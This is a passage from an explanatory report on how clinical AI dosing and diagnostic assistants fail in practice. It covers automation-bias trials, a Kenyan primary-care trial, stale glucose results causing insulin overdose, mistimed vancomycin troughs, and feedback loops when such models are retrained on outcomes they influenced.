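Whether the prescriber trusted the AI too much or was misinformed makes no difference to the patient, but it determines what the hospital should fix. If the evidence against 920 mg is visible at the bedside and the prescriber ignores it because the screen looks authoritative, training or a different display might help. If the only weight the prescriber can find for the patient is wrong, training on automation bias will not help.

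### Changing how the advice appears

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial of 44 physicians, tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and all of them received deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, an accuracy rating for each recommendation, and a traffic-light colour.

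The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This improvement is more convincing because the score covered all six cases, so a physician who became suspicious of everything would have gained on the altered cases but risked losing on the sound ones. However, the interval is wide, and the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the colours together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

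The colours also gave physicians new information, because they were based on the average rating from three other language models from different developers. In effect, the researchers had added an automatic monitor and shown its output to the physician. This supports combining clinician review with automatic checks, but such a monitor depends on the data it receives. If a weight of 92 kg were recorded in error, three more models that all read it from the same field would still show 920 mg in green.

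#### Explanations

US law's idea of independent review relies on clinicians being able to see why the software recommends something, but the evidence that explanations help them catch errors is mixed. In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. The physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

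Members of the public had the easier task of telling a harmless mole from melanoma. The written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Physicians became more accurate when the AI was right and lost almost no accuracy when it was wrong, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient.

That description may be too generous. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), reports that the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI. Wrong advice can't lower accuracy much from there. An AI could have replaced most of their wrong answers with other wrong answers and hardly changed their score. Prescribers in a hospital usually know the right dose, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy more.

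The MIT writer Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when shown the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose least with written explanations, but the gap of about eight points between the two could easily be chance. Written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which might help them decide when to ask a colleague.

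In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats for presenting a model's advice. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, physicians followed it 25–31% of the time if they saw the standard output, 30% if they also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, and 63–80% if they saw a list of possible diagnoses. In the sepsis experiment, physicians also did better with a simple recommendation than with less prescriptive advice (56.3% compared with 42.9%).

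#### Deciding before seeing the advice

The hypothetical dosing assistant displays 800 mg before the prescriber has thought about the dose. The hospital could instead have prescribers commit to a dose before seeing the recommendation. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share the researchers classed as "deferential" was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's output came first, but the physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order.

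The label "deferential" can also reflect weak dermatology skills. It covers anyone who never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and the AI was wrong in only two or three of each physician's 12 cases. A physician who ignored the AI altogether and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of those cases 69–78% of the time, and would then count as deferential if they got any of the others right. However, weak skills do not explain why the order made a difference.

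The researchers have stated this result with varying confidence. In the earlier version of the paper, they called it "clear evidence" for letting the human go first, while the published abstract says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author again describes the effect on physicians as particularly strong when they saw written explanations first.

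Asking for the prescriber's dose before showing the recommendation is still sensible, and the Imperial physicians, who decided first, caught most of the unsafe advice. But it makes the prescriber do the work that the software was supposed to save. A prescriber with 45 seconds per order would probably type in any plausible number to get to the recommendation.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the largest test, which took place during ordinary care at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, and 9,691 patients took part between April and July 2025.

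The tool ran on GPT-4o inside the patient record. As the clinical officer typed, it checked the notes and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. Clinical officers could follow the advice, change it or ignore it. The comparison group used the same record system with the tool switched off.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Physicians then judged each reported failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

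Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) corresponds to lower odds of failure with it.

The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, which matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the group with a larger share of its patients at those clinics will look worse, even if the tool helps everywhere. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it still doesn't establish a benefit, since the interval includes 1. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures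 and one more per 1,000 patients.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It was also too small to provide much evidence about rare, serious harm. Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital across the whole study, and independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool.

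The tool improved the treatment plans that clinical officers wrote but did not clearly lead to better treatment. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the plans better with the tool (odds ratio 1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34), and the diagnoses and notes improved by similar amounts. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. But clinical officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics for fever about as correctly as those without it, and they were no more likely to treat newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

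#### One thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown red, meaning it had flagged something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases and justified in the rest.

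Clinical officers rejected advice outright in only 232 cases, so the 71.6% figure does not mean that they rejected good advice that often. Even if all 232 rejections and all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses must have been cases where the clinical officer followed part of the advice. They may have ordered the test and skipped the referral, for instance. A record system that logged such responses as "accepted" would hide the problem.

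Most of the advice was good and the clinical officers often failed to use it, which supports the case for automatic checks. But they may sometimes have had good reason to ignore it. The panel worked from written records, whereas the clinical officer had met the patient and may have known that the patient could not afford the test or had already tried the drug. The trial can't show how often that was true, but it seems unlikely to explain all 716 cases, especially since the panel were experienced Kenyan family physicians who know such constraints.

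The trial has other limits. Clinical officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could compare notes, which would shrink any difference between them. A setup mistake briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Penda Health already audits its clinicians, so there may have been less to improve than elsewhere. GPT-4o is now an old model, though the red alerts suggest that bad advice was not the main problem. OpenAI gave Penda Health computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the study, and two researchers hold stock options in Penda Health.

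### From simulations to routine work

The hypothetical hospital differs from most of these studies in how often the advice is wrong and how long people have to think about it.

| Setting | Share of advice that is wrong or unsafe | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, simulated intensive care | 33% | About 7 minutes per patient, with no pressure |
| Pakistani trial, group with altered advice | 50% | 12.5 minutes per case on average |
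| Agweyu and colleagues, reviewed red alerts | 4% | 11 minutes per consultation (median) |
| Hypothetical busy round | 2% | 45 seconds per order |

Researchers have good reason to include so much bad advice, because at a rate of 2% a physician would have to review 50 patients to see one unsafe recommendation. But a physician who sees an absurd recommendation in the second or third case will be on guard for the rest of the session, unlike a prescriber who has just approved 200 sound doses in a row. Prescribers should therefore catch a smaller share of unsafe advice in practice than in the simulation. They should also reject less of the good advice, so the 284 mistaken rejections may also be an overestimate.

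Real clinicians have some advantages. They can talk to the patient, call the laboratory or come back in an hour, and a pharmacist will also look at the order. They also use the same software for months and might learn where it tends to go wrong.

That last hope may be optimistic. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted into strong and weak responders to a medicine. The physicians saw the treatment results, which showed that both groups responded equally, but still struggled to learn that the AI was wrong. The morning prescriber in the hypothetical hospital doesn't see such results after going home.

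## Late, mistimed and missing information during treatment

A prescriber who stays on the ward can still get results too late to use them. Even if the software calculates correctly and the prescriber carefully checks the calculation, the dose may be harmful because it suits the condition the patient was in several hours earlier.

### The right dose for four hours ago

The next patient, who has high blood glucose, is also hypothetical, and the numbers are not clinical guidance. The dosing assistant recommends insulin every four hours. The target is 140 mg per decilitre (mg/dL), and the patient starts at 300, a deviation of 160. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 32 mg/dL over the next four hours, and the assistant sizes each dose to remove 80% of the deviation.

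Let e(t) be the deviation from target at step t, K the share of the deviation that the assistant tries to correct, and d the number of steps by which results lag. Then:

e(t+1) = e(t) − K × e(t−d)

When results arrive promptly, d is 0. At 08:00 the assistant recommends 4 units, which lower glucose by 0.8 × 160 = 128. The deviation falls from 160 to 32 by noon and to 6.4 by 16:00, so glucose falls from 300 to 172 and then to about 146.

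Now suppose every result reaches the record one step late. The patient's glucose was also 300 at 04:00, so the first recommendation is the same.

| Time | True glucose | Newest result on the screen | Recommended insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 300 | 300, from 04:00 | 4 units |
| 12:00 | 172 | 300, from 08:00 | 4 units |
| 16:00 | 44 | 172, from 12:00 | 0.8 units |
| 20:00 | 18 | 44, from 16:00 | None |

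The deviation now goes from 160 to 32 to −96. At 16:00 the patient's true glucose is 44 while the screen shows 172, and the assistant recommends still more insulin. *Inpatient hypoglycaemia* (Ruan, Moysova and colleagues, 2020) defines the more serious of two levels of low blood glucose as anything under 3 mmol per litre, or about 54 mg/dL. The first low result appears at 20:00, when the patient's true glucose is 18, which is life-threatening.

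The harmful decision is made at noon. The prescriber sees a glucose of 300 and a dose of 4 units, and can confirm that (300 − 140) × 0.8 ÷ 32 = 4. A pharmacist who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. Physicians in the Imperial College simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses, but those doses were extreme, while this one would be correct if the patient's glucose were 300. If the hospital used this screen to test its prescribers, it would mark approval as the correct response.

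Making the prescriber decide first wouldn't help. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) designed a workflow in which the doctor proposes doses before seeing the software's. That is a sensible way to study automation bias, but a doctor who starts from the same outdated result will propose much the same dose as the software. A bedside visit at noon would also reveal little, because a patient with a glucose of 172 usually looks well. The useful clue is that the reading of 300 was taken before the last dose of insulin.

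### Stable and still dangerous

Engineers call a control loop like this one stable if the deviation eventually shrinks to zero. Mathematicians have worked out exactly when that happens. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the condition, which he credits to earlier authors. In the notation used here, it is:

0 < K < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

The upper limit for K is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and 0.618 with a delay of two. A correction that is safe to repeat when results are prompt can therefore be dangerous when they are late. At K = 0.8, the assistant is within the limit for a one-step delay, but a two-step delay would put it over the limit and the swings would grow.

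The loop treating the patient at 44 is therefore stable. If the assistant could raise glucose as easily as lower it, glucose would climb from a low of 18 to about 228, fall to about 79, and eventually settle at 140. But stability describes only where glucose ends up, and the patient may not survive the first low.

A stricter condition is that glucose should never drop below the target. For a one-step delay, the same equation gives a limit of K = 0.25, because above that value the solution oscillates. With K = 0.25, glucose goes 300, 260, 220, 190, 170. This avoids the overdose, but glucose takes 16 hours to reach 170, whereas with prompt results and K = 0.8 it reaches 172 in four. A vendor can lower K so that late results don't cause overdoses, but patients then spend longer with high glucose.

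### Insulin that is still working

The equation omits meals and treats the patient's response to insulin as constant, although illness and other drugs change it. *Hypoglycemia in the hospital* lists a common problem with otherwise appropriate doses, in which a patient gets mealtime insulin and then does not eat enough. It advises nurses to give the insulin only once the tray has arrived and the patient is ready to eat. An assistant that calculates the dose from the planned meal does not account for food the patient leaves uneaten.

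The equation also assumes that each dose finishes working before the next decision. Insulin works for hours, which creates a delay even if every glucose result is instant. Suppose the same patient gets 4 units at 08:00 and the insulin acts evenly over four hours. The ward tests again at 09:00 and gets an accurate, up-to-date reading of 268. The assistant applies its rule to the new deviation of 128 and recommends 3.2 units, although 3 of the first 4 units have yet to act. Once both doses have taken full effect, glucose is 300 − 128 − 102.4 = 69.6, about half the target.

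Clinicians call this insulin stacking. To prevent it, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends giving a rapid-acting correction only if more than three hours have passed since the last rapid-acting dose, or four for regular human insulin. The rule would block the 09:00 dose. It would allow the noon dose in the first case, where the problem was an old result, because four hours had passed since the previous dose.

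*Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use*, a review, describes a correction dose as a one-off for a single high reading in a patient who already has background treatment. Repeating such doses amounts to "sliding scale" insulin, in which staff react to each high reading as it comes. The review reports higher average glucose and more high readings with this approach than with planned background and mealtime insulin. An assistant that reacts only to the latest reading would therefore be poorly designed even if its data were perfect.

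The problem is harder to see in a program trained by reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues explain that such programs usually assume that what happens next depends only on the patient's current state and the action taken, not on earlier history. This can be reasonable if the state includes recent doses. If it includes only the latest glucose reading, the program can't distinguish a patient at 268 with three units of insulin still to act from a patient at 268 with none, and it will recommend the same dose for both.

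### Late glucose tests in intensive care

Juneja, Roudebush and colleagues (2009), in *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control*, studied software that set insulin infusion rates for 4,588 intensive-care patients at two teaching hospitals. The software calculated each rate from the latest glucose reading. Nurses were supposed to test glucose every hour, and an alarm reminded them after 55 minutes.

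Glucose fell below about 40 mg/dL 254 times, in 195 patients (4.25%). Juneja and colleagues estimate that in 170 of these episodes (67%), it fell below that level while a test was overdue. In one of their illustrations, a patient's glucose is 110 at noon and 31 at 13:20. A test at 12:55 would have found about 54, and the software would have switched to its recovery mode and calculated a dose of intravenous sugar. The researchers think timely testing would have reduced the share of patients affected to 2%.

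The median delay was only about 22 minutes, which shows that a fast-acting drug leaves little room for late tests. The estimate is rough because it assumes that glucose fell at a steady rate between tests and is based only on episodes that ended badly. Measuring how much a late test raises the risk would also require knowing how often tests were equally late in patients who came to no harm. In 116 episodes the previous reading had been above the target range, so glucose had dropped unusually fast from a level that would not have worried anybody.

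The hospitals also aimed for 80–110 mg/dL, while other researchers were already calling for higher targets. With a higher target, the same delay is less likely to harm a patient. But this is the closest real parallel to the hypothetical case, and it happened on wards with one nurse for every two patients and an alarm for every test.

### A sample taken six hours early

Even a result that the laboratory reports at once can mislead if the nurse took the sample at the wrong time. For example, the blood level of another invented antibiotic halves every six hours. Patients get it every 12 hours, and the level just before the next dose, called the trough, should be between 10 and 20 mg per litre.

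In one hypothetical case, a patient's drug level is 30 after a dose, 15 six hours later, and 7.5 at 12 hours, just before the next dose. This last level, the trough, is below the target range, so the patient needs more of the drug. But if a nurse takes the sample six hours early, the laboratory correctly reports 15, which is in the middle of the range. A prescriber who reads this as the trough will leave the dose unchanged, and the infection may survive treatment.

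Anyone who knows the sampling time can correct the reading:

trough = measured level × 2^(−hours early ÷ half-life)

Here, that is 15 × 2^(−6/6) = 7.5. The correction depends on the half-life, which varies with kidney function and can't be determined from the early sample alone. With a half-life of 12 hours, the same reading of 15 would mean an acceptable trough of 10.6.

#### How often hospitals sample early

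This problem occurs regularly with vancomycin, an antibiotic for resistant infections. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of blood sampling time deviations on vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring*, reviewed 160 blood samples from a Chinese hospital that aims for a trough of 10–20 mg per litre. Staff had taken 86% of the samples early, most often by three to four hours.

Guo and colleagues then used dosing software to predict the true trough for the 137 early samples. In 26 of them (19%), the reading was on target but the predicted trough was not. That share understates the difficulty of finding patients on the wrong dose, because 40% of the 65 patients whose predicted trough was off target had an on-target reading. In another 14 cases, the reading was off target but the predicted trough was acceptable.

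| Time before the next dose | Samples | Median overstatement | Falsely on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 16 | 11% | 0% |
| 1–2 hours | 15 | 19% | 27% |
| 2–4 hours | 65 | 26% | 15% |
| Over 4 hours | 41 | 35% | 29% |

Guo and colleagues suggest correcting the result or taking another sample if the first was more than an hour early. They rightly call this threshold exploratory, since only 16 samples fell within the hour. Also, the "true" troughs are predictions from a model that the researchers did not validate on their own patients.

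The typical error is smaller than the one for the invented antibiotic. *Early Vancomycin Concentrations and the Applications of a Pharmacokinetic Extrapolation Method* (Santalo, Baig and colleagues, 2016) estimates how fast vancomycin leaves the blood from creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function. By its formula, a half-life of six hours requires a clearance of about 134 mL per minute, which is high. At 60 mL per minute the half-life is nearly 13 hours, and a sample taken two hours early overstates the trough by only about 11%. Even so, the researchers calculated that the trough was below the recommended range for a quarter of the 48 early samples that measured at least 10 mg per litre.

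#### Why nurses sample early

Nurses sometimes schedule trough samples early on purpose. Santalo and colleagues describe a study at a large academic hospital where staff took 41% of 2,597 trough samples more than two hours early. In a later study at the same hospital, 20 of the nurses interviewed had scheduled a sample too soon, 15 of them to get the result before the next dose was due.

It is reasonable for a nurse to want the result before giving the next dose. If the laboratory takes two hours, a nurse who samples at the correct time has to give the next dose without the result or hold it back. A nurse who samples early gets a result in time, but it is not the value the dosing formula requires. This is an interaction failure because the nurse, the laboratory and the dosing formula can all work as intended and still produce an underdose.

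It may also explain why reminders have so little effect. After nurses at the same hospital were required to tick a box confirming that they had read the timing instructions, the share of mistimed samples fell from 39% to 32%, a change that was not statistically significant. Only a third of the nurses interviewed said they followed the instructions. Elsewhere, a pop-up message for prescribers raised the share of well-timed samples from 58% to 68%, but neither measure made the laboratory faster.

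Physicians at the academic hospital seem to have recognised many of the bad samples. They changed the dose after only 2% of the early samples and ordered another test after 44%. This protected patients from some wrong dose changes, but an underdosed patient had to wait for the second result.

### Doses that the record does not contain

The dosing assistant also relies on the drug record to show what the patient has received. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) examined how staff gave infusions in a 20-bed intensive-care unit in England. The unit had about one nurse per patient, and the sickest patients could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once.

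In an emergency, a doctor may order a drug aloud and write the prescription later. A nurse may keep an infusion going after the order runs out, expecting a new one. Staff sometimes run a drug faster than usual to free the line for the next drug. When a patient goes for a scan, staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions. The second nurse's check may come after the drug has started, and it often isn't independent because the two nurses check together.

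Each of these habits can make the record differ from the treatment the patient is receiving. Suppose staff disconnect an insulin infusion for an hour-long scan, but the record still shows it running. The patient's glucose rises, which looks like insulin resistance in the record. The assistant recommends a higher rate, and the prescriber, who sees the same data, approves it. Back on the ward, the patient responds normally to insulin, so the higher rate could lower their glucose too far.

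Furniss and colleagues do not count how often such gaps occur or whether they hurt anyone. Their findings came from workshops with the unit's own staff, and they deliberately excluded ordinary errors. They regard most of the variation as necessary, because a nurse who waited for a written order in an emergency could do more harm than one who acted on a spoken order. A hospital that installs a dosing assistant therefore can't simply require staff to record everything first, and has to expect gaps in the record when patients are sickest.

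### A correction as information for an AI agent

In the cases described so far, the software receives information about the patient only from measurements and records. An agent built on a language model can also use what the clinician wrote about its last recommendation. That correction becomes part of the agent's feedback and, like a test result, can be uninformative or out of date.

In the glucose case, a prescriber who notices at noon that the result is old could reject the 4 units and ask the agent to reconsider. The agent still has a glucose of 300 and hasn't been told what was wrong, so it might well suggest 3.5 units. The prescriber could instead write that the 300 was measured before the last dose, that the dose is still acting, and that the patient should get no more insulin until a new result arrives.

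Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed past hospital admissions and teaching cases to seven AI systems, releasing the evidence in stages and asking for a decision at each stage. They stopped at the first decision marked wrong in their audit, then continued from that point in several ways, giving the system no feedback, a bare instruction to reconsider, or a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason. Clinicians then rated 150 of these events without knowing which feedback the system had received.

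| Feedback | Original error repaired at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Reasoned correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a recommendation without giving a reason worked little better than giving no feedback. Corrections that gave a reason repaired 48.8 percentage points more of the errors than rejections alone did (95% interval 38.9 to 58.7), and they worked about equally well as a structured form or as ordinary prose. A rejection alone still protects the patient from that one dose, but it does little to improve the next recommendation. This is a strong argument for adding a text box in hospitals where prescribers have only "approve" and "reject" buttons.

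New unsafe problems unrelated to the original error (last column) were 10.5 points more common after a reasoned correction than after a bare rejection (interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of corrected cases ended with the error repaired, an acceptable decision and no new unsafe problem within two stages.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying some corrections after the evidence had changed. In the glucose case, the advice to give no more insulin is right at noon. If the patient starts a steroid that evening and glucose climbs to 280, an agent that still follows the noon advice will leave the patient untreated. In support, the researchers found that claims not backed by the current evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a reasoned correction, compared with 13% after a rejection.

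These figures suggest that stale advice is only part of the explanation. If each affected case had one new problem, unsupported claims would account for about 6.3 problems per 100 corrections (21% of 30.2) and 2.6 per 100 rejections (13% of 19.7). The difference is 3.7, roughly a third of the 10.5-point gap. Chen and colleagues did not trace individual claims to their origin, so some unsupported claims may not have come from the correction. Another possibility is that a corrected system changes more of its plan, which gives it more chances to make other errors.

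There are other reasons for caution. A model drafted the corrections, and the clinicians considered 72% of them fully valid and 9% risky in themselves. A prescriber might write better corrections, or only a brief one such as "no, too much". The clinicians also confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 events. In those 84, the advantage of a reasoned correction was larger, at 54 points, and the excess of new unsafe problems was about the same. The systems included small open models as well as a frontier one, and stronger models may be better at detecting when advice no longer applies.

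### Remedies and their costs

Four changes could have prevented the overdose at noon. The table shows each one applied to the hypothetical patient, whose true glucose at that time is 172.

| Change | Insulin at 12:00 | True glucose at 16:00 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 units | 44 | |
| Show the age of the result | Up to the prescriber | Between 44 and 172 | Staff must record times and read them |
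| Count recent doses | 0.8 units | 146 | Fails if the record or the assumed response is wrong |
| Let old advice expire | None until a new result | 172 | Delay and repeated approvals |
| Require a fresh test | 0.8 units | 146 | Nursing time, and delay if nobody is free |

**Timestamps** are the easiest change. The screen could show "300, sampled at 08:00, 4 units given since" instead of "300". With an antibiotic level, the software could use the sampling time to estimate the trough. But the record must give the actual sampling time. If a sample was taken six hours early and the record gives the scheduled time, the timestamp makes the wrong reading look more trustworthy. *Experience of Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring in Two Multidisciplinary Hospitals in Latvia* found that dose and sampling times were both correctly documented in 97% of cases at a hospital with a monitoring protocol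 and 19% at one without. The hospitals may differ in other ways, but the higher figure shows that good timekeeping is achievable. Even with an accurate timestamp, a prescriber with 45 seconds may not notice it.

**Counting recent doses** can be left to the software, as it already is in automated insulin pumps. At noon the assistant would start from 300, subtract the 128 mg/dL drop expected from the 08:00 dose, and recommend 0.8 units, the same as with a prompt result. This works only if the patient responds as expected. If each unit actually lowers glucose by 48 mg/dL, the patient is at 108 by noon, and the extra 0.8 units bring them down to about 70. The record must also be accurate. The count will miss a spoken order that nobody has written up, and it will include insulin the patient never received if staff disconnected an infusion for a scan. It would also be wrong if a second person adjusted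 the same dose elsewhere in the record.

**Expiry** means that a recommendation lapses once its basis is out of date. A fixed time limit is simple but crude, since a kidney result from this morning may still be valid for a stable patient while a glucose result from an hour ago is not. Advice would better lapse when something relevant happens, such as a new dose or a new result. But every lapse creates another review. If a quarter of a prescriber's 40 orders lapse before the nurse gives the drug, the prescriber has ten more to approve, and frequent requests of this kind are likely to cause alert fatigue.

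Clinicians' corrections to an agent should also expire. "No more insulin until the next result" expires when that result arrives, and the software can act on this if the prescriber writes it down. But explaining 303 rejected recommendations a month, the number calculated earlier from the Imperial results, would take prescribers about two and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

**A required fresh measurement** is the most reliable of the four for glucose, because a finger-prick test takes a minute or two and does not depend on the dose record or on assumptions about the patient's response. It helps less for the patient with three units of insulin still to act, because that patient's reading was already fresh. The assistant would have to count recent doses as well. Fresh measurements also take the most nursing time. If a test takes five minutes including the walk and the paperwork, hourly tests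 for 20 patients take 100 minutes of nursing time every hour.

As a different kind of protection, Jia and colleagues redesigned their sepsis model to avoid sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Such limits are useful against erratic software, but they would not have caught the noon dose, because it was 4 units, the same as the previous dose.

A rule that requires a fresh test must also specify what happens when that test is missing, as it often was in the hospitals that Juneja and colleagues studied. For an insulin infusion in a patient whose glucose is falling, a short pause is usually the safer default, although a long one is dangerous for someone who makes no insulin. For an antibiotic in a patient with a severe infection, holding the dose until a drug level comes back could be worse than giving it without one. A single software rule can't cover all drugs, so clinicians have to decide in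 advance, for each drug, whether a missing result should stop the treatment or let it continue.

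## How treatment changes the data used to judge and retrain the model

Even timely, accurate laboratory results can mislead the people who maintain the software. The vendor of the hypothetical dosing assistant retrains it every six months on records of patient outcomes. By then, the assistant has already influenced how prescribers treated those patients, and the treatment has affected their outcomes.

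Suppose the assistant warns that a patient is at high risk of kidney damage. The prescriber acts on the warning, and the kidneys stay healthy. The record now contains a high-risk prediction followed by no damage, just as it would if the warning had been a false alarm.

### A warning that seems to disprove itself

In this hypothetical case, the assistant flags patients with a predicted risk of kidney damage above 30%, and prescribers can then give them a protective treatment. The numbers are again not clinical guidance. The model correctly predicts that one group of patients has a 40% risk without the treatment. The treatment halves the risk to 20%, and prescribers give it to 80% of the flagged patients.

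recorded risk = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

If the hospital sees 1,000 such patients in six months, the warning reduces the number who suffer kidney damage from 400 to 240. The vendor then retrains the model on those records, and it predicts a risk of 24%. That is below the 30% threshold, so the assistant stops flagging these patients. Prescribers stop giving the treatment, and 400 of the next 1,000 patients suffer kidney damage. The next retraining restores the 40% prediction and the warnings, and the cycle repeats.

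Under the hospital's current care, 24% of such patients do suffer kidney damage, so the figure is correct. But to decide whether to treat, a prescriber needs to know how many would suffer it without treatment.

Training on all the old and new records together does not solve the problem, because the predicted risk hovers around 30% and the warnings switch on and off. In the long run, patients get the treatment in about five out of eight periods, because a 24% risk in those periods and a 40% risk in the other three average 30% (5/8 × 24% + 3/8 × 40% = 30%).

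*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a forecast with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. More effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate, so a hospital might abandon a model whose forecasts were helping patients.

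### Stable models and better ones

Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, expressed this mathematically. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed, but here it depends on the model. Each retraining fits the next model to data that the current one helped to produce:

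θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use.

The kidney case has no stable prediction, because any prediction above 30% leads to a recorded risk of 24%, and any prediction of 30% or less leads to 40%. Among whole percentages, the optimal prediction is 31%. It has the lowest squared error because it is the closest prediction to the resulting 24% that still keeps the patients in treatment, but it overstates the recorded risk by seven percentage points.

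Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A sharp treatment threshold breaks this condition, since lowering a group's prediction from 31% to 30% stops treatment for every patient in the group.

Suppose instead that prescribers respond gradually, always treating a percentage of patients equal to twice the predicted risk. A prediction of 40% still leads them to treat 80%, and the recorded risk is still 24%. But after retraining, the predictions go to 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, and eventually settle at 28.6%. Prescribers then treat 57% of patients, and the model's predictions match the recorded risk, but 286 of every 1,000 patients suffer damage, compared with 240 under the original model.

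*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can also be far from optimal. But "optimal" here refers to prediction error, so even an optimal model may not be the best one for patients. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however strongly they influence events, but finds that they are often undesirable. The model that hovered around 30% was accurate on average but left patients untreated three-eighths of the time.

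More recent theory is somewhat reassuring about whether retraining settles. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) divides an outcome into a part that does not depend on the model and a part proportional to the model's prediction. In the gradual example, the first part is the untreated risk of 40% and the second is −0.4 times the prediction. Hardt shows that a suitable penalty on large predictions makes retraining settle even when the model's influence is very strong. If that influence is the same for everyone, the resulting predictions are a scaled version of the first part, so the model still ranks patients correctly.

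The ranking can go wrong if treatment works better for some patients than for others. Suppose group A has an untreated risk of 50%, which treatment halves, and group B has an untreated risk of 40%, which treatment cuts by only a tenth. If prescribers respond gradually as before, Hardt's formula gives stable predictions of 33% for A and 37% for B. The model ranks group A lower, although patients in group A are at higher risk without treatment and benefit much more from it.

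### A forecast that confirms itself

A prediction can also make itself come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's death. Doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The paper contrasts this with a prediction that a patient will return to hospital, which may prompt a follow-up that prevents the return.

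In another hypothetical case, 1,000 patients have a severe infection. Half respond quickly to the first dose of an antibiotic and half respond slowly. The hospital has always given everyone a long course, after which 80% of the quick responders and 50% of the slow responders recover. On a short course, only 20% of the slow responders would recover.

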